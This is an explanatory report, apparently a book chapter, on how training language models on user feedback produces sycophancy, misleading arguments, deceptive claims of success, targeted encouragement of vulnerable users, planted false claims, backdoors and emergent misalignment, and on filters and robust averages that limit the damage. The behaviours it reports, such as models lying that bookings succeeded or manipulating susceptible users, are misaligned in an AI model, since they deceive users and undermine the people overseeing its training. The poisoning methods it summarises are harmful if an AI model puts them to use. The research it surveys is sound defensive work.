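### Sycophancy that comes before preference tuning

Sycophancy has sources other than ratings, and in some models ratings may not be the main one. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models with three to eight billion weights, whose developers had released checkpoints from each stage of training. Three tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user objected, took the user's side on a matter of opinion, and flattered the user or spared their feelings when giving advice. The table averages the results over the three models.

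| Sycophantic behaviour | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on example answers | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| Flattering or sparing the user | 47% | 78% | 79% |

Most of the increase in the last two rows came from fine-tuning on example answers. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In the model OLMo 3, agreement with the user's opinions rose from 82% to 94% during a later stage that rewarded answers software could verify rather than ones people liked.

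These results count against the common view that preference tuning is the main cause of sycophancy. Human approval may still contribute, because people's liking for agreement can also affect the example answers. OpenAI, for instance, fine-tunes on answers written by people or by existing models, and some of those models may already be sycophantic. None of the three models in the study was trained with a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a mass-market product, so the results are weak evidence about the GPT-4o update. But a developer who corrected only the bias in users' ratings would probably still have a sycophantic model.

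### Outcomes that users cannot see

Users could in principle recognise when a chatbot is helping them flatter themselves. They are much less likely to catch an error when they lack the time or access needed to check the answer.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model trains on approval from people in this position. One model read passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about each, and argued for its choice. A second model wrote programs. The researchers trained both with RLHF, then paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The judges had relevant experience and earned more for correct verdicts.

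Training raised people's approval rate for outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly increased the share of outputs that were correct. The difference came from wrong answers that had become more convincing. In one version of the reading task, the reward model had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, so it reflected the pooled preferences of many users. The judges accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before this training and 70.2% after. If each wrong answer had the average chance of acceptance, most of a large crowd would have rejected it before training and accepted it afterwards.

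The reading model had learned to support its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model had learned to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run, and its code was harder to read. The programming result is less surprising, because that model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests available. Wen and colleagues had chosen this reward to imitate how people checked programs in a pilot study, and it agreed with people's verdicts nearly as well as people agreed with one another.

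In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to train a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users instead of paid judges. They repeated the cycle of conversation, rating and training several times. In one task, users asked the model to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of travelling.

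In another task, the simulated users asked a chatbot for support with problems such as drug use. Most of them rated sound advice highly. A small group, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings when it encouraged them in harmful behaviour. Even when this group was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average rating or a test on typical users would not have revealed this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't either. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using an AI to filter out bad conversations, but these measures helped in only some cases and led to subtler manipulation in others.

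Both experiments used models with seven or eight billion weights, which are small by current standards, and the second relied on personality descriptions that made susceptible users easy to spot. But developers have since begun to train on the kind of feedback the researchers warned about. OpenAI added its thumbs reward less than six months after Williams and colleagues published their results. Cursor now retrains its coding model on users' reactions every few hours, and that model has also gamed its reward. The GPT-4o episode supports the warning about training on approval but not the one about targeting susceptible users, because OpenAI described flattery of users in general. Still, a model that remembers each user has access to the kind of clues that the model in the second experiment used.

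### What nightly training on polite users does

Kongsilp studied a similar process for much longer, with models that trained every night on reactions to their own work. The study covers 127 runs of up to a year, mostly with a model of 0.6 billion weights, and some with one of 1.7 billion. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks for a simulated user, and a judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. Overnight training then adjusted a small adapter to make similar behaviour more likely. Regular exams on separate tasks measured the results. The experiments compared judges, including the true outcome, the model itself and a separate program that read the user's reaction.

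In the online-shopping tasks, models that learned from the true outcome improved from 13 points out of 100 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own work, even with the user's comments, improved at first and then declined. In the year-long runs, they peaked at an average of 52 points around day 6, returned to their starting level by day 14, and finished the year with 5. Four adapter designs all had the same problem.

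The program that read users' reactions exists in three versions. The second misread polite resignation as approval and ruined three runs, each of which had trained on one to three failed attempts on the first night. In one of these attempts, the model bought nothing, and the shopper warmly thanked it for trying and left. The scores of all three runs fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered.

The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and ignored the reaction if not. It misread 1.0% of resigned or politely unhappy reactions as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. After two weeks, four of its five runs had between 53 and 60 points. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite goodbye. But clear verdicts were rare, so the model had only about two good examples a day. By day 60, the four surviving runs had fallen to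 between 9 and 22 points. Kongsilp does not know why. Other runs had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer examples, so scarcity alone may not explain the decline.

Kongsilp also compared 97 of the shopping runs after 14 days. Models tended to have lower final scores when more of the attempts they had trained on were failures, with a rank correlation of −0.81 (where −1 would mean that more failures always went with a lower score). He calls this partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to train on. Excluding the runs that learned from the true outcome weakened the correlation to −0.61.

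The first night is a fairer test because every model started at about the same level. Of 20 runs that used the reaction-reading program, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with 3 points or fewer. Of the other 13, one never trained on anything and ended with 6 points, and the other 12 ended with at least 28. This is strong evidence that early false approval caused the low scores, at least in this shop. However, the skill was simple. The successful models learned little more than to complete a purchase instead of browsing until they ran out of steps, and the collapsed models had stopped buying.

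In the customer-service tasks, where customers could not see the outcome, even the third version of the program chose failed attempts 80% of the time, although it read the reactions correctly. After 30 days of training on these attempts, the larger model's score over all exam tasks fell from 23% to 4%. Training only on true successes also lowered the score, to 13%, apparently because most of those successes were airline tasks and the model got worse at the rest. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on the airline tasks, where models trained on true successes ended at 35% and those trained on customers' thanks ended at 2%.

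The models in this study were very small, the users were simulated, and each model had only one user at a time, so the speed of collapse would not carry over to a system such as ChatGPT. In a pooled system, one polite goodbye would be a tiny part of a night's training and could not ruin the model. The false approval would still carry over. Kongsilp suggests looking at later events, such as returned goods and cancelled bookings, which reveal failures that the customer did not notice at the time.

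### When models shape the opinions they learn from

A developer who trains on people's judgments usually treats those judgments as independent of the model. They become less independent as people use the model and adopt some of its opinions. Those opinions then appear in people's later ratings and messages, where the developer mistakes them for new evidence.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop will eventually make a population settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, who all want to estimate the same quantity. Everyone makes noisy observations of it. The people tell the AI what they believe, the AI combines their beliefs and announces the result, and each person treats the announcement as independent evidence. But part of it is the person's own earlier belief, which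 therefore gets counted again. A false consensus is certain if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself.

The left-hand side is the factor by which an old belief gains or loses weight each time it goes from the people to the AI and back. With 100 people and trust of 0.11 in both directions, the factor is 1.21, so after 20 round trips an early mistake has about 45 times its original weight. New observations accumulate at a steady rate, so they can't keep up with this exponential growth. With trust of 0.09, the factor is 0.81, so after 20 round trips the mistake has about 1.5% of its original weight, and the group's estimate approaches the truth.

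If trust stays fixed as the number of users grows, the formula makes lock-in almost unavoidable for a popular chatbot, since with a million users, trust of just over 0.001 in each direction is enough. If the AI instead divides a total trust of 1 equally among its users, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means people would have to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group gets larger. They also note that fact-checking, and abilities that a model acquires from sources other than people, work against lock-in.

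They next simulated the loop with 100 AI agents that started from opinions posted on Reddit. An AI authority summarized all the agents' opinions, and the agents revised their opinions after reading the summary. On all four topics tested, the agents began with varied opinions and converged on a view near one end of the range. The result depends heavily on how the agents behave. All were copies of one small language model, were told how much to trust the authority, and saw no new evidence. Real people may be more stubborn, and they talk to one another.

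The best evidence from real users comes from Qiu and colleagues, who studied the WildChat logs of about 167,000 people over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Lock-in should reduce this variety over time, but it fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. Variety should also fall faster after each switch to a new version, which has learned from more recent human data. On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downward at all three switches the researchers could study, though some other measures gave a different result for one of them. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed downward, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

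This is suggestive evidence that people's messages became less varied after model updates, but it covers only three switches, and something else may have changed at the same time. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. People might also write about fewer subjects because they have learned what a chatbot is good for, without changing their opinions. The hypothesis also requires that people's beliefs became less accurate, and none of these measures shows whether they did.

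The individual steps in the loop have better support than the loop as a whole. Cheng and colleagues found that one conversation with a flattering AI can make people more certain that they are right, and OpenAI found that users' ratings can make a model more flattering. But OpenAI reversed the change within days, which the mathematical model does not allow for. A stronger test would randomly assign users to versions that either were or were not trained on recent feedback, then track their opinions over several updates. Qiu and colleagues point out that chatbot companies are best placed to run such a test.

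## How one wrong source spreads through a shared model

Biases in users' ratings do damage because most people share them, but a false belief held by even one person can also get into a shared model. Suppose a parent tells an assistant that its warning about honey and babies is out of date, and that a little honey is safe from the age of six months. This is false, because honey can carry bacteria that cause infant botulism, and the usual medical advice is not to give it to babies under one. If the assistant keeps the correction only in that parent's notes, one baby is at risk, but if the developer trains the shared model on it, the claim can reach every family that uses the new version.

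### How one update changes other answers

Training on the claim about honey adjusts weights that the model also uses to answer other questions. For one small training step, a standard approximation gives the effect on the answer to another prompt, B:

change in log p_B ≈ η × (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …)

Here p_B is the probability of a particular answer to prompt B, and η sets the step size. The numbers a₁, a₂ and so on measure how strongly each weight affects the answer in the training example, and b₁, b₂ and so on measure the same for the answer to B.

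An imaginary model has three weights. The gradient of the log-probability is (2, 1, 0) for the false answer about honey, (1, 2, 0) for a baby porridge recipe that contains honey, and (0, 0, 3) for an answer about income tax. With a step size η of 0.1, one step on the false answer raises its log-probability by 0.5 and the recipe's by 0.4. If both had a probability of 10%, they now have about 16% and 15%. The tax answer's probability doesn't change because it depends on a different weight. A real model has billions of weights, and two answers rarely depend on entirely separate ones.

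Suppose an assistant answers 10 million health questions a day, one in 10,000 of them touches on the false claim, and the model repeats the claim each time. It would then give 1,000 wrong answers a day, or 90,000 in three months. If users rated 0.6% of those answers, the share that programmers rated when using Cider Chat, the developer would receive six ratings a day, mostly from people who asked because they didn't know the answer.

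One correction among many, like a single programmer's reaction in Cursor's training, usually has too little influence to spread through a shared model. A false claim gains influence if its source repeats it, or if few other people give feedback on the subject. The developer can also amplify it by accident. To make sure a model learns a claim, a developer may train it on dozens of restatements and practice questions, much as O'Neill and colleagues did with their invented facts, and the model then learns the claim more reliably even if it is false.

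### Planting a claim with thumbs-up ratings

Feedback poisoning is older than today's chat assistants. In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and let it learn from its conversations. Within a day, users had gotten it to post racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft took Tay offline and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group. Some of the worst posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user told it to, so they are poor evidence of what Tay had learned. The damage was easy to see, whereas an attack on a model that learns from ratings takes effect only in a later version and may change only its answers to a few questions.

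In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could plant a claim this way. Their simulated attacker could only write prompts and rate responses thumbs up or thumbs down. In the main test, the attacker's ratings made up 10% of the 2,000 training examples, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The researchers used KTO to train a model with seven billion weights on this mixture, then asked it questions with two possible answers, one of them planted. The revised version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, added open-ended questions, which are closer to what real users ask.

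| What the attacker planted | Chose it from two answers, before | Chose it from two answers, after | Produced it in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 5% | 51% to 65% | Almost never |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Almost never |
| Insecure code | 0% to 3% | 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

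The figures for the invented animal are less alarming than they look, because a model picking at random between two answers would choose the planted one half the time. The weaker version of the attack reached 51%, so it stopped the model from favoring the other answer but didn't make it favor the planted one. In open-ended answers, the model mostly went back to what it had learned before. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them false, it produced the planted facts in 16% of answers.

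The result for code is more worrying. The planted flaw switched off a security check, a habit that is common in public code, so the model only had to use something it already knew more often. Hilel and colleagues suggest that this is easier than introducing a new idea against existing knowledge. (The two versions of the paper disagree about how much false feedback the code test needed. The earlier one gives 40% of 5,000 examples for the 53% figure, and the later one gives 10% of 2,000.)

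When the model was trained with DPO instead of KTO, it chose the planted claim in about 11% of the two-answer questions and produced it in 5% of open-ended answers. The researchers call these effects comparable to those of KTO, but the effect on the two-answer questions is several times smaller.

These experiments show that a thumbs-up can change what a model treats as true, as well as its style. They don't show that one person could do this to ChatGPT. If a developer trained on a million ratings, the attacker would need to supply 100,000 of them to reach the 10% share used in the main test. Nobody filtered out the false ratings, and commercial systems may have safeguards that the researchers could not test. The ordinary feedback also did little to counteract the false ratings, because it was unrelated to the planted claims and the model had already trained on the same collection.

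### The number of bad examples and their share

A large product is harder to attack than a small one if poisoned examples must make up a certain share of the training data, because honest feedback from its many users dilutes the false feedback. If a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, the product's size doesn't give it this protection.

In the financial news test, diluting the false feedback with ordinary examples weakened the attack only modestly. With 1,000 false examples, the model chose the planted headline 85% of the time when there were 2,000 ordinary examples and 73% of the time when there were 10,000. Without any false feedback, it chose the false headlines 27% and 32% of the time, so the effect of the attack fell from 58 percentage points to 41, while the false share of the examples fell from a third to an eleventh. The revised paper reports the same 73% with only 100 false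 examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. This stronger claim is doubtful, because the earlier version gives 73% for 1,000 false examples.

The best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters comes from a much larger experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

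Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to how developers use feedback. They trained an eight-billion-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but mixed in examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. But further training on clean text alone gradually weakened a similar attack, and the researchers didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into a finished assistant.

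A secret trigger is an easy thing to teach because no honest example contradicts it. A claim about honey is different, since many users and documents will contradict it. Suppose f people vote for a false answer and h people vote for the true one, in comparisons of the same two answers. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits their votes exactly gives the false answer a probability of

f / (f + h)

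With 250 false votes, the probability is 4.8% if there are 5,000 honest votes and 96% if there are only ten. The formula does not include honest votes on other subjects, even if there are ten million of them, although in practice they affect how the reward model scores answers in general. Hilel and colleagues explain their result similarly. The false examples all push the model in one direction, while most of the ordinary ones push it in unrelated directions and so cannot cancel them.

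The effect of bad examples therefore depends on their share when honest people also give feedback on the same question, and otherwise on their number. As a product grows, more people vote honestly on questions about honey, so an attacker needs more accounts to outweigh them. Growth gives much less protection to answers about a disease that only three specialists in the world understand.

Theory gives some further reason to doubt that a few false ratings are always enough. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites an analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that misleading RLHF on a fixed set of comparisons may require adding many false ones. It also notes that a false preference has a less direct and less predictable effect than a false numerical reward. The attacker in Souly and colleagues' work could write the training examples, which a person pressing thumbs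 buttons can't do.

### New facts that leak into unrelated answers

A claim can turn up in a model's answers to unrelated questions even if nobody planted it on purpose. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how often this happens. They had an AI write 1,320 short texts, each with one of 12 keywords, such as a colour, a country or a job. They trained a model on one text at a time, mixed with ordinary training data, and then tested it on other subjects.

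One text contained a fantastical account of hurricanes and the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning this text, the model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water, although nothing in the text was about water pollution. Its answer for polluted water was "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

The researchers call this priming, and score it as

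priming = average of (probability of the keyword after training / probability before)

over a set of test prompts on the same theme, such as other questions about colour. A score of 10 means that the keyword became ten times as likely on average. If the probability of "vermilion" was one in a million to begin with, a tenfold increase would hardly ever show. If it was 2%, the model would now use the word in one answer out of five.

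The effect was much weaker on prompts about other themes, such as jobs, but still present. Three presentations of a text were enough to start the leakage, even with 20 batches of training data between presentations. When Sun and colleagues trained a model on two texts with different themes, each leaked as much as it had alone. If this holds for larger numbers, a model that learns thousands of corrections at once will accumulate leaks from many of them. However, the experiment tested only pairs of texts. Each batch also contained only eight examples, so one text influenced each update far more than one user's correction would in a mass product.

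Texts with more surprising keywords leaked more. Training on a text usually caused leakage if the model had given its keyword a probability below about one in a thousand in that context, and caused very little above that level. The pattern held for three families of models, but the researchers could not explain it.

This is a problem for learning from corrections because a correction is worth making only if the model would have given a different answer, so the right word is often one to which the model gave a low probability. If a library changes its opening time from nine to an unusual time, quarter past eleven, training on the new time may also make the model more likely to answer "quarter past eleven" for other libraries, where the correction doesn't apply. The leakage was much weaker when the researchers put the text in the model's prompt and left the weights unchanged. Rewriting the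 text to make the keyword less surprising also reduced the leakage by at least half.

### From narrow bad advice to broad misbehaviour

Training a model on wrong answers in one subject can also change how it behaves in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Nature, 2026). The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of malicious answers was about 50%.

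The same insecure code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues concluded that the model generalises from the apparent intent behind an answer as well as its content.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect with wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model that had learned to give bad advice on car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, it first suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misbehaviour than obviously wrong advice, and subtle errors are also harder to filter out.

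Most of these experiments trained models on written answers. The OpenAI team also used reinforcement learning, giving a reasoning model higher rewards for wrong answers, and this also caused broad misbehaviour. A reward contains much less information than a written answer, so the result suggests that the model already had some representation of bad behaviour that training could strengthen.

Wang and colleagues found evidence of such a representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into simpler patterns. One pattern was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that training on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate the kind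 who would give such advice and behave badly in other ways too.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on four open models and got similar results. Strengthening individual patterns in ordinary models made as many as 62% of their answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for the origin of these patterns, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

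#### How much bad advice it takes

The OpenAI team mixed right and wrong answers in different proportions, in sets of 6,000 examples. The model misbehaved when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code it took 75%. The internal pattern became more active at only 5%, when the model still passed every behavioural test. Because every set was the same size, 25% always meant 1,500 examples and 5% always meant 300, so we can't separate the effect of the share of wrong answers from the effect of their number.

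*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that some harmful examples cause more misalignment than others, which suggests that their number is an imperfect guide to their effect. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), training GPT-4.1 on 100 stories about sabotage had almost no effect. After training on 2,000 stories, the model recommended an unsafe option to users who had been rude to it in 8% to 64% of cases, depending on the scenario, but still gave polite users safe advice.

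That kind of dependence on context is common. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models unrelated questions, each one both plainly and with an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers to plain questions | Misaligned answers in code format |
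|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Good examples had hidden the problem from ordinary tests without removing it. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when someone was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

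In a pooled system, bad feedback normally arrives mixed with a lot of good feedback. If one group of users rewards bad advice about investments, the model may misbehave only in conversations that resemble theirs, and a developer who tests general questions would miss the problem. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) found that when researchers diluted a misaligned model by combining it with a harmless one, the broad misbehaviour faded before the specific bad advice did. A model can therefore pass a test for broad misbehaviour and still give the bad advice it first learned.

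#### Repair with good examples

Wang and colleagues also found that the misbehaviour was easy to reverse. They fine-tuned the version of GPT-4o that had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. About 120 examples of correct code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. The same number of examples of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, but that model wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with correct code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to their original level by the end of the training.

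The later work on conditional misalignment makes this result less reassuring. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned similar models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The models then behaved well on ordinary questions but still misbehaved on prompts with features of code. The two studies are compatible, because OpenAI used correct code for its most successful repair and tested it with ordinary questions. Together they suggest that a developer should repair a model with good examples on the same subject as the bad ones and test it on prompts that resemble the bad examples.

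It is unclear how often ordinary feedback could cause emergent misalignment. The training examples in these experiments were mostly synthetic and consistently wrong, whereas real users make varied mistakes and usually mean well. When the OpenAI team used incorrect answers written by people, the model became broadly misaligned only if it had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned at the start. But users do make consistent errors when they can't check an answer. In Kongsilp's simulated customer service, 80% of the attempts chosen for training were failures, well above the 25% that was enough to cause misalignment with bad health advice. Those models lost skill, but they were not tested for malice.

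### True corrections that fail to spread

Suppose the developer discovers the false claim about honey and trains the model on the right answer. The new version answers correctly when asked whether a nine-month-old can have honey, but it may still list a teaspoon of honey in a porridge recipe for a nine-month-old. Training on one answer changes others to the extent that they depend on the same weights in the same way. It does not work through the logical consequences of a fact, even one as simple as leaving honey out of the recipe.

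This would explain how one model can make both kinds of mistake. Vermilion spread to answers about the colour of sand, with which it has no logical connection, perhaps because sentences about colour use many of the same weights. A recipe and a safety warning are logically connected, but they look very different and may share fewer weights. Both the leak and the correction that stops short would then come from a mismatch between the weights that two answers share and the facts that connect them.

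Researchers often call the consequences of a changed fact its ripple effects, after a 2023 paper by Cohen and colleagues. Sun and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that adding new information to a model can cause mistakes in later reasoning. For example, a model that learns from the sentence "A is the mother of B" may be unable to say even who A's child is.

In the experiments on planted claims, Hilel and colleagues' model was trained on false feedback and then chose the invented facts from a pair of answers up to 65% of the time, but it hardly ever mentioned them in open-ended answers. There is little reason to expect thumbs-up ratings for a true and equally unfamiliar fact to work better. A developer who tested such a correction with multiple-choice questions could conclude that the model had learned it, while users who asked open-ended questions still got the old answer. Repairing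 misaligned models with good examples had a similar limit. It could remove the misbehaviour on plain questions, but some of it remained when the same questions were in code format.

A correction that covers only the direct question can also hide how much of the error remains. In the earlier example with 1,000 wrong answers a day, suppose 200 are replies to parents who ask outright about honey, and 800 are recipes, cough remedies and weekly meal plans. If training fixes only the direct answers, the other 800 remain. They are also harder to notice, because parents who ask for a meal plan are not thinking about honey.

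The developer can add some of the consequences to the training data, such as recipes for babies that leave out honey. Someone has to foresee where the fact matters, though, and each added example can have side effects. A shared document avoids some of these difficulties because a model with the rule in its prompt can apply it to the question at hand. But the system still has to look up the rule when a parent asks for a porridge recipe without mentioning honey.

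## Limiting, tracing and undoing wrong corrections

A developer can stop a false correction, such as the one about honey, at several points. It can discard feedback from sources it distrusts, combine the remaining feedback so that outliers matter less, cap how much any one person can change, and limit the situations a change applies to. If the claim still reaches the public, the developer has to find and undo it. All of these measures can also stop a correct claim, particularly one that few people make.

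### Filtering out unreliable sources

In August 2022, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that adults in the United States could talk to and rate on a public website. Meta planned to retrain it on these conversations in large batches, and *BlenderBot 3* (2022) notes that this would require learning methods that could withstand adversarial users. Xu, Ju and colleagues estimated in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) that about 30% of participants held adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages.

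Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, looked for ways to detect such "trolls" from the labels they gave. They trained a program to tell safe messages from offensive ones, using 200 messages labelled by simulated users. Half of the users were honest, and half were trolls who usually gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The most successful filter worked like this:

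1. Divide the messages into several parts. Train a model on all the parts but one, use it to predict the labels in the part left out, and repeat for each part.
2. Count how often each user's labels disagree with the predictions.
3. Remove all the labels of any user who disagrees too often.
4. Remove the remaining users' individual labels that disagree.
5. Train the final program on what is left.

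The table gives the final program's error rate with different filters.

| Filter | No trolls | Trolls who usually give the wrong label | Trolls who submit only subtly offensive messages and call them safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Removes suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Removes suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Removes both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 5% |

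The combined filter undid most of the damage from ordinary trolls, although only 54% of what it removed was troll data. All three filters made the results in the last column worse. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because no honest user had labelled similar messages, so nothing in the data contradicted the trolls. A false claim about a rare disease may go uncontradicted in the same way.

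Filtering helped less with real users. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on 94,428 thumbs ratings from BlenderBot 3's users, and removing suspicious users raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on 22,928 ratings from paid workers reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered user ratings raised this only to 89.2%. The comparison favours the paid workers, because similar workers supplied the correct answers for the test. Even so, using about a quarter as many ratings from paid workers improved accuracy much more than filtering the user ratings did. Feedback from adversarial conversations was still somewhat informative. The workers approved of 81% of the replies that users had liked in those conversations, compared with 77% of the replies that nobody had rated.

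Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, proposed a filter that needs no test questions. Users choose between answers from two models, one of which is known to be better. The probability that a user picks the better model's answer is

1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often a fully careful user would pick it, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.9, a careful user picks the better model 90% of the time, someone who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time, and someone with an η of 0.5 picks it 70% of the time. In tests with 400 simulated users, training on the most attentive 80% raised the new model's win rate against the original by 1 to 6 percentage points. The filter did nothing when the two models were equally good, since careful and careless users then make the same choices on average.

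This method measures whether people agree with the developer's ranking of the two models, so it treats someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's shorter answers as careless. It also fails to detect an attacker who lies only about honey.

Other research confirms that filters tend to remove people who are merely unusual. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found that most spammers' labels resemble those of good annotators, so filters that look for odd behaviour can remove honest people with minority opinions instead. With most of the methods tested, removing more annotators narrowed the range of opinion without catching spammers more accurately. One dataset creator interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) described quality filters that removed African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular.

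The choice of filter can also reverse the result. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed annotators whose ratings were highly inconsistent. This reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved the mean rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many of the inconsistent answers came from people who had no real opinion but had to give one. That is plausible, but the change doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. They also note that consistency checks can't detect raters who interpret the question differently, such as one who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when others take it to mean "emotionally supportive".

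A gentler approach than excluding unreliable annotators is to give their feedback less weight. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates annotators' reliability and the underlying preferences together, much as the Dawid–Skene method does. This preserves more information, but annotators who are right about something most others get wrong will still look unreliable.

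### Medians and other robust averages

Suppose ten people rate an answer from 1 to 100. Nine give it 4 and one gives it 100. The mean is 13.6, more than three times the rating nine of them gave, but the median is 4. The median would still be 4 if three more people changed their ratings to 100. If six of the ten gave 100, the median would be 100, because it resists extreme ratings only while they are a minority.

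A median also doesn't reflect how strongly a minority feels. In the earlier example, information about Pell Grants raised the average benefit but left most students slightly worse off, so a developer who used the median would leave that information out.

Thumbs ratings have no extreme values, so taking their median adds little and gives the same result as a majority vote. Robust rules are more useful when people's feedback becomes separate updates to the model's weights, because one update can be thousands of times larger than the rest. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues introduced a well-known rule for this, Krum, in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017). The developer sets f, the largest number of bad updates it expects among n. For each update, Krum adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then applies the update with the smallest total. Its guarantee requires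 n to be greater than 2f + 2.

For instance, five sources might propose changing a weight by 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 9.0. With f set to 1, each update gets a score based on its two nearest neighbours.

| Proposed change | Squared distances to the two nearest | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.4 | 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.13 |
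| 9.0 | 57.76 + 60.84 | 118.60 |

Krum applies the change of 1.1, whereas the mean would be 2.74. Discarding the other four updates makes learning noisier, so some versions average several of the best-scoring updates.

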